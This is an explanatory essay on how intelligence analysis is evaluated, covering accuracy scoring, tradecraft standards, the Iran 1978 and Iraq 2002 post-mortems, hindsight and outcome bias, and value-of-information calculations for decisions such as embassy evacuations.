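Welton Chang and three colleagues, including Mandel and Tetlock, also doubt the theory behind the techniques. A procedure that reduces overconfidence may make analysts underconfident instead, which is a real danger because the Canadian analysts whose forecasts Mandel and Barnes scored were already underconfident. Breaking a judgment into many small steps can also do harm, because each step can introduce a mistake and the mistakes can add up.

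The Good Judgment Project's experiment with probability training is better evidence that method can affect accuracy. The project could test its training because it was already scoring forecasts, whereas US agencies chose their tradecraft standards without such a test.

Tetlock and Mellers's main complaint in *Intelligent Management of Intelligence Agencies* (2011) is that the agencies have placed "a massive institutional bet" on a "home-grown theory of good judgment" (quoted in Marcoci et al.), which holds that analysts who follow tradecraft guidelines will be more accurate. They want agencies to measure accuracy and use the results to find out which of their practices work, including how they select, train and reward analysts.

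They think this matters because an agency can easily mistake a change in caution for an improvement. Suppose analysts are watching 100 governments, 50 of which will fall. They warn about 30 of these and raise false alarms about 10 others. After critics attack them for missing a collapse, they warn more readily, catching 40 of the 50 but raising 20 false alarms. By the usual statistical measure, they have not become better at telling shaky governments from stable ones. When critics next complain about false alarms, the analysts will go back to warning less. Tetlock and Mellers call this "accountability ping-pong". Progress would mean catching 40 with only 10 false alarms. An agency that doesn't check outcomes can't tell whether its new standards have achieved that or have just made analysts hedge more.

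Tetlock and Mellers also set out the best case for judging method, in *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations* (2011). Blaming analysts for events nobody could have foreseen is unfair and demoralizing. People who answer only for results may hide behind the consensus, or defend a bad forecast by insisting that only the timing was wrong. They may also manipulate the results. When the food company H. J. Heinz paid managers bonuses only if earnings rose from the year before, some shifted the timing of shipments to produce steady growth, at a cost to the company. Managers of analysts could similarly add easy questions to raise scores.

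People can manipulate judgments of method too. Tetlock and Mellers warn that analysts may focus on convincing superiors that they are rigorous, and that reviewers may go easy on one another. Managers can also call unpopular analysts sloppy, though a good accuracy record would give those analysts some protection. Selective enforcement is a related danger. The Contrarian's *When Intelligence Judgments Become the Problem* criticizes the CIA's public retraction of reports in 2026 on the grounds that such reviews normally happen inside the agencies.

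Several of the standards would be worth keeping even if they did nothing for accuracy. A reader who knows that a key source has a grudge can discount it, and one who can tell facts from assumptions can challenge the assumptions. Clear terms for probability let someone score the estimates later. Agencies also need some way to judge explanations and other analysis that they can never check against events. These are good reasons to require sound tradecraft, but they don't justify treating a high grade as a sign that an estimate is probably right.

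US agencies could test that link with records they already have. By 2008 ODNI had data on thousands of graded reports. Cleared researchers could compare the forecasts in those reports with what happened, as Mandel and Barnes did in Canada, and then check whether reports with higher grades were more accurate. They would have to compare reports on questions of similar difficulty, since analysts may take more care over hard ones. They could also test each standard separately, because careful sourcing might improve accuracy while maps and charts do not.

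## Post-mortems: judging analysis after a failure

If an analyst gives a 10% chance of a coup in Country X and the coup happens, the Brier score for that forecast is 0.81, whether the analyst had bad sources, misread good ones or was unlucky. Finding out which requires a post-mortem, an inquiry after a perceived failure into how analysts reached their judgment. The investigators read the evidence the analysts had, compare it with what the analysts wrote, and interview the people involved. They might discover a problem the agency can act on, such as that all three sources on Country X were repeating what they had heard from one general, who was part of the plot.

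The US government has released long post-mortems on two of its best-known failures, over Iran in 1978 and Iraq in 2002.

### Iran in 1978

The Shah of Iran, a close US ally, fled his country in January 1979 after a year of mass protests. According to *Policy Perception and Misperception*, President Carter had complained about his intelligence agencies to the CIA's director and two other senior officials on November 11, 1978, and ordered a review. Byrne (2019), in *Intelligence Reporting on the Iranian Revolution*, adds that the head of the CIA's analysis branch then commissioned a separate study, mainly from Robert Jervis, a political scientist working there as a consultant. Jervis later used the study in his book *Why Intelligence Fails*.

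Devlin and Jervis (1979), in *Analysis of Performance on Iran's Domestic Crisis mid-1977*, had no doubt that the analysts had failed to foresee the Shah's fall. The analysts had received scattered reports in the summer of 1978 that he was in serious trouble but did not recognize what the reports meant. Devlin and Jervis found it much harder to say whether the analysts' judgment was unreasonable given what they knew at the time.

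Nearly everyone in the US government thought the Shah was strong and his opponents were weak and divided. Analysts expected the opposition to split. If it did not, and the unrest became serious, they expected the Shah to use force. He had done so in 1963, and he had been on the throne for more than 35 years.

Both expectations were plausible, but almost nothing the analysts were watching could prove them wrong until the regime was already collapsing. If the Shah held back today, he might still crack down tomorrow. His restraint sometimes even reassured the analysts, who took it as a sign that the situation was not that bad. Evidence helps to decide between two explanations only if it is more likely under one than under the other. The Shah's restraint in June did not meet that test, because he would have held back whether he was waiting for the right moment or had lost his nerve.

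Devlin and Jervis thought analysts should have noticed this and warned their readers that proof of a mistake would probably come very late. Analysts also had some evidence to examine, since the Shah had wavered all year and said that his commitment to liberalization ruled out widespread repression, and the United States was urging him to use as little force as possible. Yet the CIA produced no paper on whether he would crack down, and none mainly about whether the regime could fall. Nobody pointed out that expecting a crackdown conflicted with expecting the opposition to split, since a crackdown would probably unite the opposition, while waiting for a split gave it time to grow.

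The study put much of the blame on the way the CIA worked. Analysts spent much of their time writing short items on the latest events for a daily publication. One article in September 1978 covered the Shah's mood, the army's loyalty and the opposition in 15 paragraphs of two or three sentences each. Because the bad news arrived a little at a time, analysts got used to it. Devlin and Jervis imagined an analyst who fell into a coma in the fall of 1977 and woke up the next summer. The change would have astonished him, and he might have questioned his assumptions.

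The analysts also knew very little about ordinary Iranians. No US official had asked a rank-and-file protester what he wanted, and the analysts did not know what Ayatollah Khomeini was saying on the recordings his followers passed around. Millions of people apparently hated the Shah, but Devlin and Jervis found the word "hate" in official documents only once, in a report that one ayatollah hated another.

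They recommended that analysts set out their evidence, compare several explanations, make explicit predictions and submit to criticism from colleagues and outside experts. They thought better methods would have improved the chances of seeing the danger before November, but probably not much before September.

Byrne thinks part of the failure lay in getting reports to senior officials. Diplomats and analysts had sent Washington detailed reports on the religious opposition, but senior officials may never have seen them, partly because some were sent in low-priority formats. A post-mortem that examined only the analysts could not fully assess that problem.

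### Iraq in 2002

In October 2002, as Congress debated a war, US intelligence agencies issued a National Intelligence Estimate on Iraq's weapons of mass destruction. They judged that Iraq had restarted its nuclear weapons program and could have a bomb by the end of the decade. They also judged that it had biological weapons and mobile plants for making them, and that it was producing chemical weapons again and probably had up to 500 metric tons of them. The WMD Commission's *Case Study* recounts that investigators who searched the country after the invasion found that all of this was wrong. The agencies had been right about little except that some of Iraq's missiles exceeded the United Nations range limit.

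The Senate Intelligence Committee's July 2004 report on the failure concluded that most of the estimate's main judgments either overstated the underlying intelligence or had no support in it. The committee's chairman, Pat Roberts, blamed "collective group think" (PBS, 2004). The committee also noted that when the analysts admitted uncertainty, they sometimes implied that Iraq's programs might be even bigger than they had judged.

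The WMD Commission, a presidential commission led by the judge Laurence Silberman and the former senator Charles Robb, later reviewed the failure. Its *Report to the President of the United States* (2005) called the agencies "dead wrong" in almost all their prewar judgments about Iraq's weapons of mass destruction. It blamed poor collection of information, serious errors in analysis, and a failure to tell policymakers how much of the analysis rested on assumptions.

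The analysis of aluminum tubes that Iraq was trying to buy illustrates the errors. Most agencies thought the high-strength tubes were for centrifuges, which enrich uranium. Iraq said they were for rockets, and they matched the tubes in rockets it had declared to inspectors in 1996 in both dimensions and material. Analysts set this match aside because the tubes *could* have worked in centrifuges, and they dismissed Iraq's explanation as a cover story. The WMD Commission wrote that they had built "a theory that almost could not be disproved". This was a worse mistake than the one over Iran, because the match with the rockets was real evidence against the centrifuge theory, whereas the Shah's restraint fitted both explanations of his behavior until late in the crisis.

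The sourcing was just as weak. Almost all the agencies' information about Iraq's alleged mobile biological weapons plants came from one man, code-named Curveball, who had made it up. His stories fitted what analysts already believed. Some intelligence officials had serious doubts about him before Secretary of State Colin Powell presented the case against Iraq to the United Nations in February 2003, but nobody told Powell. The agencies also used reports from another source after the Defense Intelligence Agency had learned that he was a fabricator.

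About halfway through the commission's inquiry, Congress passed the 2004 act that created the Director of National Intelligence and led to the tradecraft standards in ICD 203. The commission added 74 recommendations. It urged the president to back the new director against the older agencies, question analysts much harder and rethink his daily briefing, in which repeated reports from a single source could look like confirmation. It was not confident that the agencies would listen. Insiders had told it that the agencies had "an almost perfect record of resisting external recommendations". Devlin and Jervis had asked for alternative explanations and clearly stated evidence in 1979, but no formal rule required analysts to provide them until 2007.

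### Would better reasoning have found the truth?

In *Why Intelligence Fails*, Jervis returned to the Iraq case. He agreed that the analysts had made serious mistakes but doubted that correcting them would have led to the right answer. Saddam Hussein had used chemical weapons, hidden his weapons programs and obstructed inspectors. He had since given up his weapons but still behaved as if he had something to hide, even at the risk of an invasion. Only a handful of his advisers knew about some of these decisions. According to the Hudson Institute's *The Slippery Nature of Secrets*, a review of the book, Jervis thought the analysts' interpretation was "very plausible, much more so than the alternatives", but they were far too certain of it. Jervis expected that harder questions from policymakers would have led the agencies to express more doubt but reach much the same conclusion. He also noted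 that Israeli intelligence assigned a team to argue the opposite case, and the team failed to convince its colleagues.

The commission wrote that if the agencies had openly based their estimate on Iraq's past conduct, the estimate would still have been wrong but "far more defensible". An analyst who did this could have earned top marks for tradecraft and still misled the reader about whether the weapons existed.

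Better method would have improved the estimate's Brier score, but not enough to make it a success. The estimate stated flatly that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons. Taken as a probability of 100%, that claim scores 1, the worst possible result. A careful analyst who said 70% would have scored 0.49, which is much better but still worse than the 0.25 that anyone could get by saying 50%.

The commission disagrees with Jervis about how much smaller. It accepted only in part the defense that no agency could have concluded that Saddam was disarmed. In its view, analysts could not have been expected to learn what only a few Iraqis knew, but they "could and should have come much closer" to the truth.

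Jervis's argument is more convincing for chemical weapons than for nuclear weapons. The Carnegie Endowment (2004), a research institute in Washington, points out that the State Department's intelligence bureau dissented at length on the nuclear program and the tubes. The bureau's analysts were part of the same intelligence community and had lived through the same decade of Iraqi deception, so a more accurate nuclear judgment was clearly possible. In another analysis, the Carnegie Endowment (2004) describes the agencies' more cautious position on chemical and biological weapons in early 2002. They had no direct evidence that Iraq still had such weapons, but they thought some stocks could remain. Jervis would expect roughly this judgment from careful analysts, and it falls short of a finding that Iraq had disarmed.

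The two inquiries into the history disagree about when the caution disappeared. Carnegie sees a marked shift in the October estimate, while the commission says the agencies had made most of the fundamental errors, and presented them to policymakers as findings, well before then. Some of the remaining caution never reached the public, because the unclassified version of the estimate left out the summary of confidence levels and replaced the dissents with phrases such as "most analysts believe".

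Other critics say Jervis underrated political pressure. In a reply quoted in Duck of Minerva's *Politics, Intelligence, and Academic Analysis*, he said such pressure would also have led analysts to endorse the administration's view of Saddam's links to terrorism, which they never did.

### Hindsight bias and outcome bias

Everyone who investigated these failures already knew the outcome. Hindsight bias is the tendency to think a known outcome was more predictable than it really was. In a 1975 experiment, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff had people read about a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Readers who did not know the result gave the British, on average, about a 34% chance of winning. Others read the same account with an added sentence saying that the British had won, and they put the chance at about 57%. In a further experiment, he asked people who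 had been told the outcome to answer as if they did not know it, and they still rated it more likely than people who really did not know.

A reviewer with this bias will be unfair to a good analyst. If the evidence justified a probability of 34% and the reviewer remembers it as justifying 57%, an analyst who said 34% will seem to have missed something.

Outcome bias is the tendency to judge a decision by its result, even when the judge knows exactly what the decision-maker knew. The psychologists Jonathan Baron and John Hershey tested this in 1988 by asking students to rate a doctor's decision to operate on a man with heart disease, on a scale from 3 (clearly correct) to −3 (inexcusable). Every student read that 8% of patients die from the operation. The average rating was a little under 1 when the patient survived and about 0 when he died. The odds were on the page in both cases, so misremembering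 them cannot explain the difference.

These were short exercises, and nobody knows how large the effects are in an official inquiry that lasts a year. Investigators take the danger seriously. Devlin and Jervis wrote that a reviewer cannot avoid being influenced by the outcome. They added that a reviewer can read the documents in a sensible order, while the analysts got them in fragments and had deadlines to meet. Staff of the Senate committee tried to disregard the postwar discoveries until they had finished studying the prewar intelligence, but Fischhoff's second experiment suggests that people who try to disregard an outcome are still influenced by it.

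One partial safeguard is to ask whether a fault would still be a fault if the estimate had been right. Using a known fabricator as a source would have been a mistake even if Iraq had had the weapons. The assumption that Saddam had kept some of his old stocks is harder to condemn, because most people would have called it shrewd if the search teams had found them. Devlin and Jervis applied the same test to their own advice. They wanted analysts to consider alternatives because this generally improves analysis, and warned against justifying the advice by pointing out that the main view of Iran had been wrong.

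### Why failures alone cannot show what causes failure

Even a reviewer free of these biases can draw the wrong lesson by studying only failures. Suppose two agencies each publish 200 estimates, of which 20 fail. At both agencies, a post-mortem finds that in 16 of the 20 failures the analysts considered no alternative explanation. This looks like the cause. But the other 180 estimates might tell different stories:

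| | Failed | Held up | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency A, no alternatives considered | 16 | 144 | 10% |
| Agency A, alternatives considered | 4 | 36 | 10% |
| Agency B, no alternatives considered | 16 | 54 | 23% |
| Agency B, alternatives considered | 4 | 126 | 3% |

At hypothetical Agency A, analysts who considered alternatives failed as often as those who did not, while at hypothetical Agency B they failed far less often. The two agencies' post-mortems would be identical because they examine only failures. Even Agency B's figures would not show that considering alternatives prevents failures, since its analysts may have skipped that step mainly when they were short of time or information, which could itself have caused the failures.

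This makes it hard to know why successive inquiries find the same faults. The agencies may have ignored good advice since 1979. Or most intelligence reports, including the correct ones, may contain unexamined assumptions and thin evidence, so that investigators find these faults wherever they look. The WMD Commission warned that the flaws it found in the intelligence on Iraq were "still all too common". But if the flaws are common and most estimates turn out well, something else must help to explain why the intelligence on Iraq was so wrong.

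Studying only missed dangers also teaches analysts to worry about one kind of error. Devlin and Jervis pointed out that post-mortems rarely examine false alarms, such as predictions that a government will fall when it survives. US estimates in the late 1950s and early 1960s said that the Shah probably could not last, and his survival made later analysts reluctant to predict his fall again. Devlin and Jervis suspected that many of the people who were right about him in 1978 had wrongly predicted his downfall before.

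Something similar happened with Iraq, which fits Tetlock and Mellers's description of "accountability ping-pong". In 1990 the agencies judged that Iraq was unlikely to have a nuclear weapon until the late 1990s. After the Gulf War of 1991 they discovered that it had been much closer. The WMD Commission found that analysts were so shaken by this that they were determined not to underestimate Iraq again, which contributed to their overestimating it in 2002.

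### Reviewing successes, and reviewing blind

The commission did study one success, the agencies' correct assessment of Libya's nuclear and chemical weapons programs, and gave much of the credit to new ways of collecting information. But Libya and Iraq differed in so many respects that comparing them cannot show how much the analysts' methods mattered.

The British review of 1951 was better designed in this respect because it covered correct assessments as well as wrong ones. Riehle reports that the reviewers attributed the three errors about China to weaker knowledge of the Far East than of the Soviet Union. They could make that comparison because the review included the Soviet assessments. If they had read only the three failures, they might have blamed the drafting.

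Reviewers could avoid hindsight bias if they did not know the outcome. An agency could take a random sample of old estimates, some right and some wrong, and give each file to experienced analysts who had never worked on the subject. These reviewers would see only the evidence available at the time, and would list the faults in the reasoning and state their own odds before the agency revealed what had happened. If the faults they listed were more common in the estimates that failed, the agency would have good reason to train analysts to avoid them. If the reviewers' odds were no better than the original analysts', the question was probably just hard.

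ODNI's tradecraft graders already work from a random sample of reports and leave accuracy out of their grades. But they see mainly the finished report, while a post-mortem team also reads the raw intelligence, which is where the problems with Curveball were. A blind review would need both the report and the raw intelligence. It would also have to leave out famous cases, because any analyst reviewing a 2002 file on Iraq's weapons would already know what the search teams found.

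## Decision value: what information is worth to a decision

The decision value standard judges analysis by how much it improves officials' decisions. A blind review could show an agency how well its analysts reason, but not whether any official decided better because of them. Decision analysts, who apply probability theory to practical choices, have a formula for this improvement.

Ronald Howard, a leading decision analyst at Stanford University, set it out in 1966. He imagined a construction company bidding for a contract that will go to the lowest bidder. The company does not know its rivals' bids, but a clairvoyant offers to reveal the lowest one. Howard worked out what the company could expect to earn if it chose its bid after hearing from the clairvoyant, and subtracted what it could expect to earn on its own. The difference is the most it should pay:

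Value of information = expected result with the information − expected result without it

Both terms assume that the decision-maker picks the best option given what they know. The first is an average over everything the clairvoyant might reveal, because the company has to decide whether to pay before it hears the answer.

### The coup in numbers

Suppose that evacuating the embassy in Country X means a loss of 10, and that a coup with the staff still there means a loss of 40. The units could be millions of dollars, or points that combine money, danger and embarrassment, as long as both losses use the same ones. The official knows only that coups occur in 20% of six-month periods. Staying has an expected loss of 0.2 × 40 = 8, which is less than 10, so the official stays. The official should evacuate if the probability of a coup is above the break-even point of 10/40, or 25%.

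Now bring back the well-informed service, with its calibrated forecasts of 70% and 7.5%:

| Forecast | How often | Expected loss if staff stay | Loss if staff leave | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 20% | 28 | 10 | Leave |
| 7.5% | 80% | 3 | 10 | Stay |

The expected loss is now 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 3 = 4.4, so the forecasts are worth 8 − 4.4 = 3.6. A perfect source would let the official evacuate only before coups, for an expected loss of 2. It would be worth 8 − 2 = 6, and no intelligence about the chance of a coup could be worth more to this official.

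If evacuation costs 30, perhaps because the embassy is hosting peace talks, the break-even point rises to 75%. Neither forecast reaches it, so the official always stays, and the forecasts are worth nothing to the decision even though they are as accurate as before.

Decision value also differs from influence. Suppose the service becomes overconfident and says 95% whenever it should say 70%, which worsens its Brier score. If evacuation costs 10, the overconfidence does no harm, because the official would have left at 70% anyway. If evacuation costs 30, an official who trusts the 95% will leave, paying 30 to avoid an expected loss of 28. The forecasts now influence the decision much more, but their value has fallen from zero to −0.4. An official who knew about the overconfidence could discount the 95% and stay, which would keep the value at zero.

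A forecast's value can also differ from how satisfied the customer is with it. An official who hopes to stay may be grateful for a forecast of 7.5% and annoyed by one of 70%. But when evacuation costs 10, the entire value of 3.6 comes from the 70% forecasts, because the official would have stayed even without the 7.5% forecasts.

### When the more accurate service is worth less

The more accurate of two forecasting services can be less valuable to a decision-maker, even if every forecast is perfectly calibrated. Suppose Service A forecasts a 24% chance of an event five times in six and 0% otherwise, while Service B forecasts 50% one time in twenty and about 18.4% otherwise. A's Brier score is 0.152 and B's is 0.155, so A is slightly more accurate.

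If evacuation costs 10, A's forecasts never reach the break-even point of 25%, so they are worth nothing. When B forecasts 50%, staying has an expected loss of 20, so evacuating saves 10. B makes that forecast one time in twenty, so B's forecasts are worth an average of 0.5 each.

A's strength is recognizing periods of complete safety. This is no help to someone who would have stayed anyway, but it would be useful to an official who can evacuate for 4 and would otherwise always leave:

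| Source | Brier score | Value if evacuation costs 4 | Value if it costs 10 | Value if it costs 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Service A | 0.152 | 0.67 | 0 | 0 |
| Service B | 0.155 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Well-informed service | 0.0975 | 0.8 | 3.6 | 0 |
| Perfect source | 0 | 3.2 | 6 | 2 |

Accuracy and decision value are still closely connected. If many officials would each lose 40 in a coup, and their break-even points are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, a calibrated service's average value to them is 40 times half the discrimination term in its Brier score. That comes to 1.25 for the well-informed service, 0.16 for A and 0.09 for B. A better Brier score is therefore a reasonable sign of greater value when nobody knows the customers' stakes, but it can mislead an agency serving one particular customer.

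### Blackwell's result

Sometimes one source is at least as good as another for every customer, whatever the decision or the stakes. In *Comparison of Experiments* (1951), the statistician David Blackwell called the first source more informative than the second and worked out when this happens. It is certain to be true if someone could imitate the second source just by adding random noise to the first.

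For example, a clerk who saw only the well-informed service's forecasts could imitate Service B. The clerk would randomly pick 17% of the forecasts that gave a 70% chance of a coup and 2% of those that gave a 7.5% chance, then relabel them "50%" and all the rest "18.4%". Coups would follow the relabeled forecasts exactly as often as they follow B's. An official with the original forecasts could have them relabeled this way, and so can never do worse than an official who relies on B.

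Blackwell proved the reverse for questions with two possible answers, such as whether there will be a coup. If one source is at least as good as another for every decision, someone could produce the second by adding noise to the first. In 1953 he extended this result to questions with more answers.

He also gave a test for the two-answer case, which QuantEcon's *Blackwell's Theorem on Comparing Experiments* explains as a comparison of how widely the forecasts are spread. For any break-even point, the test takes the average amount by which each source's forecasts fall below it, counting forecasts above it as zero. The more informative source must have an average at least as high at every break-even point. At 10%, A's average is 1.7 percentage points and B's is zero. At 25%, A's is 5 and B's is 6.25. Neither source has the higher average at both points, so an agency can't choose between them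 without knowing something about its customers.

Even the well-informed service is not more useful than A to everyone. An official who could evacuate at a cost of 2 would do so whether that service gave a probability of 7.5% or 70%, and so would gain nothing from it, whereas A's occasional 0% would prevent a needless evacuation. Real sources are often similarly hard to rank because each has information the others lack.

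### Putting a value on intelligence

Oldham's *A Value for Information*, published in the CIA's journal during the Cold War, used war games to compare different kinds of intelligence about Soviet nuclear forces. In each game, US planners aimed their weapons using an estimate that was wrong by a chosen amount. The value of a better estimate was how much it reduced damage to the United States.

With roughly the forces expected in 1970, locating Soviet missile sites to within about 1,500 feet was useful, but greater precision added no value. If US warheads were much smaller and more accurate and the Soviet sites much stronger, precision was useful down to about 300 feet. An agency that scored only accuracy would have kept rewarding its analysts for greater precision after it stopped being useful.

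Oldham also proposed expressing the value in dollars by calculating what it would cost to get the same reduction in damage by buying more weapons. This gives the price of a substitute. If the government would not have bought the weapons at that price, the information is worth less than they cost.

Kelly and Peterson (1973), in *First Quarterly Technical Report*, a study for the Pentagon's research agency, thought that buyers of intelligence systems should follow the value-of-information rule but seemed to ignore it. They found that collectors cared a great deal about how useful information on an event would be if the event happened, but paid much less attention to how likely the event was or whether the information would affect anyone's decision.

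Military officers came closer to the rule in May 1976, when twelve of them at the headquarters of the US European Command had to recommend how ready the fleet should be to evacuate foreigners from Lebanon. Kelly and Gulick (1979), in *Decision Template Concept*, describe what they did. About half wanted the fleet to carry on as normal, and the rest disagreed about how far to raise the alert. They scored each option for danger to the people awaiting rescue, political embarrassment, lost training and lost flexibility, and a computer worked out which option was best at different odds:

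| Chance of an evacuation | Best option |
|---|---|
| Up to 40% | Normal operations |
| 40 to 70% | Ships off the coast |
| Above 70% | Stronger force, with more aircraft and communications |

The intelligence staff put the chance at around 50%, which favored stationing ships off the coast. The table shows where better intelligence could have helped. Raising the estimate to 60% would not have changed the decision, while lowering it to 35% would have kept the fleet on its normal routine.

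At 50%, the expected loss was 26 points with ships off the coast and 29 with normal operations, so choosing the better option saved only 3 points. Knowing for certain whether they would have to evacuate anyone would have let the officers cut the expected loss to 13. Kelly and Gulick were demonstrating their company's software, and gave no evidence that officers who used it made better decisions than those who did not. But the case shows that a military staff in a crisis can state its stakes well enough to use the formula.

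Agencies have found it harder to do this routinely. RAND, a research organization, began a project for the US Army in 1989 on measuring the operational value of intelligence. Almost 30 years later, the Air Force still had no consistent way to value its surveillance flights, according to another RAND study, *Assessing the Value of Intelligence Collected by U.S. Air Force Airborne Intelligence* (Tingstad, Goldfeld and colleagues, 2021). Units that did assess their flights tended to count things like hours of surveillance, and often got no feedback from the people who had requested the information.

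Tingstad and colleagues recommend that assessors first ask "value for what?", because a general dividing drones between two regions needs different information from an officer deciding whether to divert one tonight. They suggest comparing costs with indicators such as the number of objects analysts identify. These indicators are still proxies, since a crew can identify dozens of trucks without affecting anyone's decision. The researchers' simulations of strikes on a wanted person are closer to the formula. They used one, two or three drones, in clear and cloudy weather, so the researchers could compare the results with and without the extra information.

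### What precise probabilities add

Some analysts see no point in distinguishing a 60% chance from a 70% chance when both are partly guesswork. Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, tested this on 888,328 forecasts from the Good Judgment Project. They rounded each forecast to the middle of a range, as if the forecaster had used words, and measured how much worse the Brier scores became:

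| Rounding | Average loss of accuracy, all forecasters | Average loss, superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Seven terms that US analysts now use | 0.7% | 6.1% |
| Seven equal ranges | 1.9% | 40.4% |
| Three levels of confidence | 11.8% | 236.1% |
| Two categories, likely or unlikely | 31.4% | 562.0% |

The superforecasters' percentages are so large partly because their scores were already close to zero. On the median question, rounding to seven equal ranges worsened their scores by 10.2%. The forecasters were making finer distinctions than vague language can express, at least on questions that closed within months, but most of them lost very little accuracy with the current US terms.

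These are losses of accuracy, and the loss to a decision may be larger or smaller. Precision is valuable to a decision when a vague term covers probabilities that call for different actions. The official terms "likely" and "very unlikely" would preserve the full 3.6 that the well-informed service is worth when evacuation costs 10, because 70% and 7.5% are far from the break-even point. But "unlikely" covers everything from 20 to 45%. An official with a break-even point of 25% should stay if the probability is 21% and leave if it is 44%, but can't tell from the word "unlikely" which to do.

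In 2011, President Obama's advisers gave him estimates from 35 to 95% that Osama bin Laden was living in Abbottabad, Pakistan. Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2015) recount in *The Value of Precision in Geopolitical Forecasting* that Obama wondered whether the numbers "disguised uncertainty". The disagreement mattered a great deal if he needed 50% to approve a raid, but not if he would have approved one at 30%, since every estimate was higher than that. The numbers at least exposed the disagreement, which the CIA's original phrase, "strong possibility", had hidden. When Obama asked about the disagreement, the agency's deputy director, Michael Morell, who had said 60%, explained that the mistakes over Iraq had made him wary of circumstantial evidence.

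### Where the formula is hard to apply

The formula requires a specific decision and known stakes, and agencies often have neither. Kelly and Peterson point out that a collection system may last for years and inform decisions that nobody has thought of yet. Officials may also have political reasons not to say how many lives they would risk for national prestige. In one study, Kelly and Peterson therefore had people rate the importance of different kinds of information, for example by rating one region twice as important as another. The ratings helped to compare collection systems, but more information about an important region would not necessarily change what anyone does.

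A rough estimate of the break-even point is often enough. An official who can't put a price on an embassy may still be able to say that a one-in-four chance of a coup would be too high. Analysts can also calculate the value for a range of stakes, as the officers did with the odds in the Lebanon case. If the same source has the highest value throughout the range, they don't need the exact figures.

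A National Intelligence Estimate has many readers, and each may have a different break-even point. An agency could in principle add up what the estimate is worth to all of them, because one official can use it without leaving less for the others. But the agency would have to compare an ambassador's gains with a general's, and decide what to do if the two are working against each other. Averaging across evenly spread break-even points avoids that problem only by assuming that every customer matters equally.

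The value of intelligence is harder to calculate when adversaries can react. The coup calculation treats the chance of a coup as fixed, but plotters who learn what triggers an evacuation can plant false warnings. If they could cause a warning every time, an official who still trusted the service would always leave, losing 10 each time, and would do worse than with no intelligence. Oldham's war games let the Soviet Union retaliate but not mislead the analysts.

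Some reactions make intelligence more valuable. A warning that leads plotters to call off a coup prevents violence as well as protecting the staff. Analysts get credit for this under the decision value standard, but not under an accuracy score. However, measuring this benefit requires knowing what the plotters would have done without the warning.

Many officials also value reports that confirm what they already plan to do. The formula can still assign value to the source of such a report, even though the report itself seems to be worth nothing, because the formula is applied before anyone knows what the source will report. Similarly, a medical test can be worth having even if it comes back clear, because it might have found a problem. Confirmation may also affect other choices. Kelly and Gulick expected a staff whose analysis supported its first opinion to gain confidence and find it easier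 to explain its recommendation. The analyst can include the benefits in the calculation if this leads officials to act sooner, persuade an ally or stop paying for more surveillance, but it counts only as satisfaction if it changes nothing except how they feel.

The assumption that customers choose well is the hardest to defend. In one of Kelly and Peterson's cases, a staff member compared the political risks of two reconnaissance planes. In figures that the researchers disguised for secrecy, the old plane had a 20% chance of being attacked and would probably not survive, while the new one had a 10% chance of provoking a political reaction. By the staff member's calculation, the old plane was six times worse. The policymaker replied that nobody could reduce such a complex matter to numbers, and recommended keeping the old plane. He may have known something that the analysis left out, but he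 refused to discuss what would follow if the plane were shot down.

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman had a similar experience in Israel. *An Experiment in Decision Analysis in Israel in 1975* (Lanir and Kahneman, 2006) describes a report the two prepared for the foreign minister during peace talks with Egypt. They asked 19 people, including intelligence analysts and academics, how the success or failure of the talks would affect the chances of 22 events that Israel's leaders hoped for or feared. They did not try to make the leaders put values on these events, an idea Kahneman thought completely unrealistic.

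The experts expected the outcome of the talks to make little difference to 12 of the events, but they thought failure would make war with Syria about 10 percentage points more likely. The foreign ministry's director-general called that "a small difference", though a decision analyst would count it as a tenth of the harm of a war. The minister was also largely indifferent to the numbers, but he said the report had been unusually helpful because a few of its judgments surprised him and made him think harder. That may have improved his decisions in ways that a calculation based on the stated odds would not capture.

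An agency therefore needs to distinguish an analysis's value to a sensible customer from its value to the agency's actual customer. If an official refuses to leave unless the forecast probability is at least 80%, even though leaving makes sense at 25%, the well-informed service's forecasts are worth nothing to that official and 3.6 to a sensible replacement. Blaming the analysts for the difference would be unfair, but an agency that counted only the 3.6 could keep producing excellent forecasts that helped nobody. To measure the actual value of its work, an agency would have to compare decisions that officials made with the analysis and without it, but agencies usually ask the officials instead.

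## Policymaker satisfaction and influence as measures of value

Agencies can measure whether officials read a report, whether they are satisfied with it and whether it influences their decisions, though influence is by far the hardest to measure. These measures can differ for the same report. Suppose the ambassador in Country X finds the report of a likely coup alarming and badly written, but evacuates the embassy because of it. A colleague in Washington calls it the best thing he has read all month but does nothing differently, and a third official never opens it. The value-of-information formula also requires knowing whether the new decision was better than the old one, which even a good measure of influence would not show.

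### Asking the customers

Agencies attach feedback forms to many of their reports to ask customers whether the report was useful and timely, whether it met their needs and whether they used it in a decision. Riehle writes that few customers fill in the forms, and that those who do tend to be the most or least satisfied.

Feedback forms can mislead if officials with strong reactions are more likely to return them. Suppose 200 officials receive a report, and 20 are delighted, 10 are annoyed, and 170 think it is fine. If half of the delighted and annoyed officials reply, along with three of the others, the agency gets 18 forms. Ten of these, or 56%, are from delighted readers, although only 10% of all readers were delighted.

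In 2014 GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined whether customers of the Department of Homeland Security's intelligence office found its work useful. FEDweek reported that their views were mixed, though the department's leaders and its state and local partners were among those satisfied. The office planned to use questionnaires to learn what interested its customers. According to HSToday, it had not checked whether the questionnaires did this, and in 2023 GAO recommended that it check.

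Senior officials are more likely to react in person. The briefer who delivers the President's Daily Brief passes their comments and questions back to the agencies. A Defense Intelligence Agency office that supports the Pentagon's leaders watches whether they read the analysis, ask follow-up questions or criticize it. These reactions are better evidence of readership than a feedback form that most people ignore. But Riehle notes that officials comment most often when they are dissatisfied, so analysts are more likely to hear that a report didn't matter than that it did.

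Agencies also interview their customers. ODNI conducts hundreds of interviews a year with senior customers and must report the results to Congress. The Defense Intelligence Agency's liaison officers ask decision-makers every year how useful the intelligence was. Officials occasionally name a report that helped with a decision, but often no single report stands out and they can speak only in general terms.

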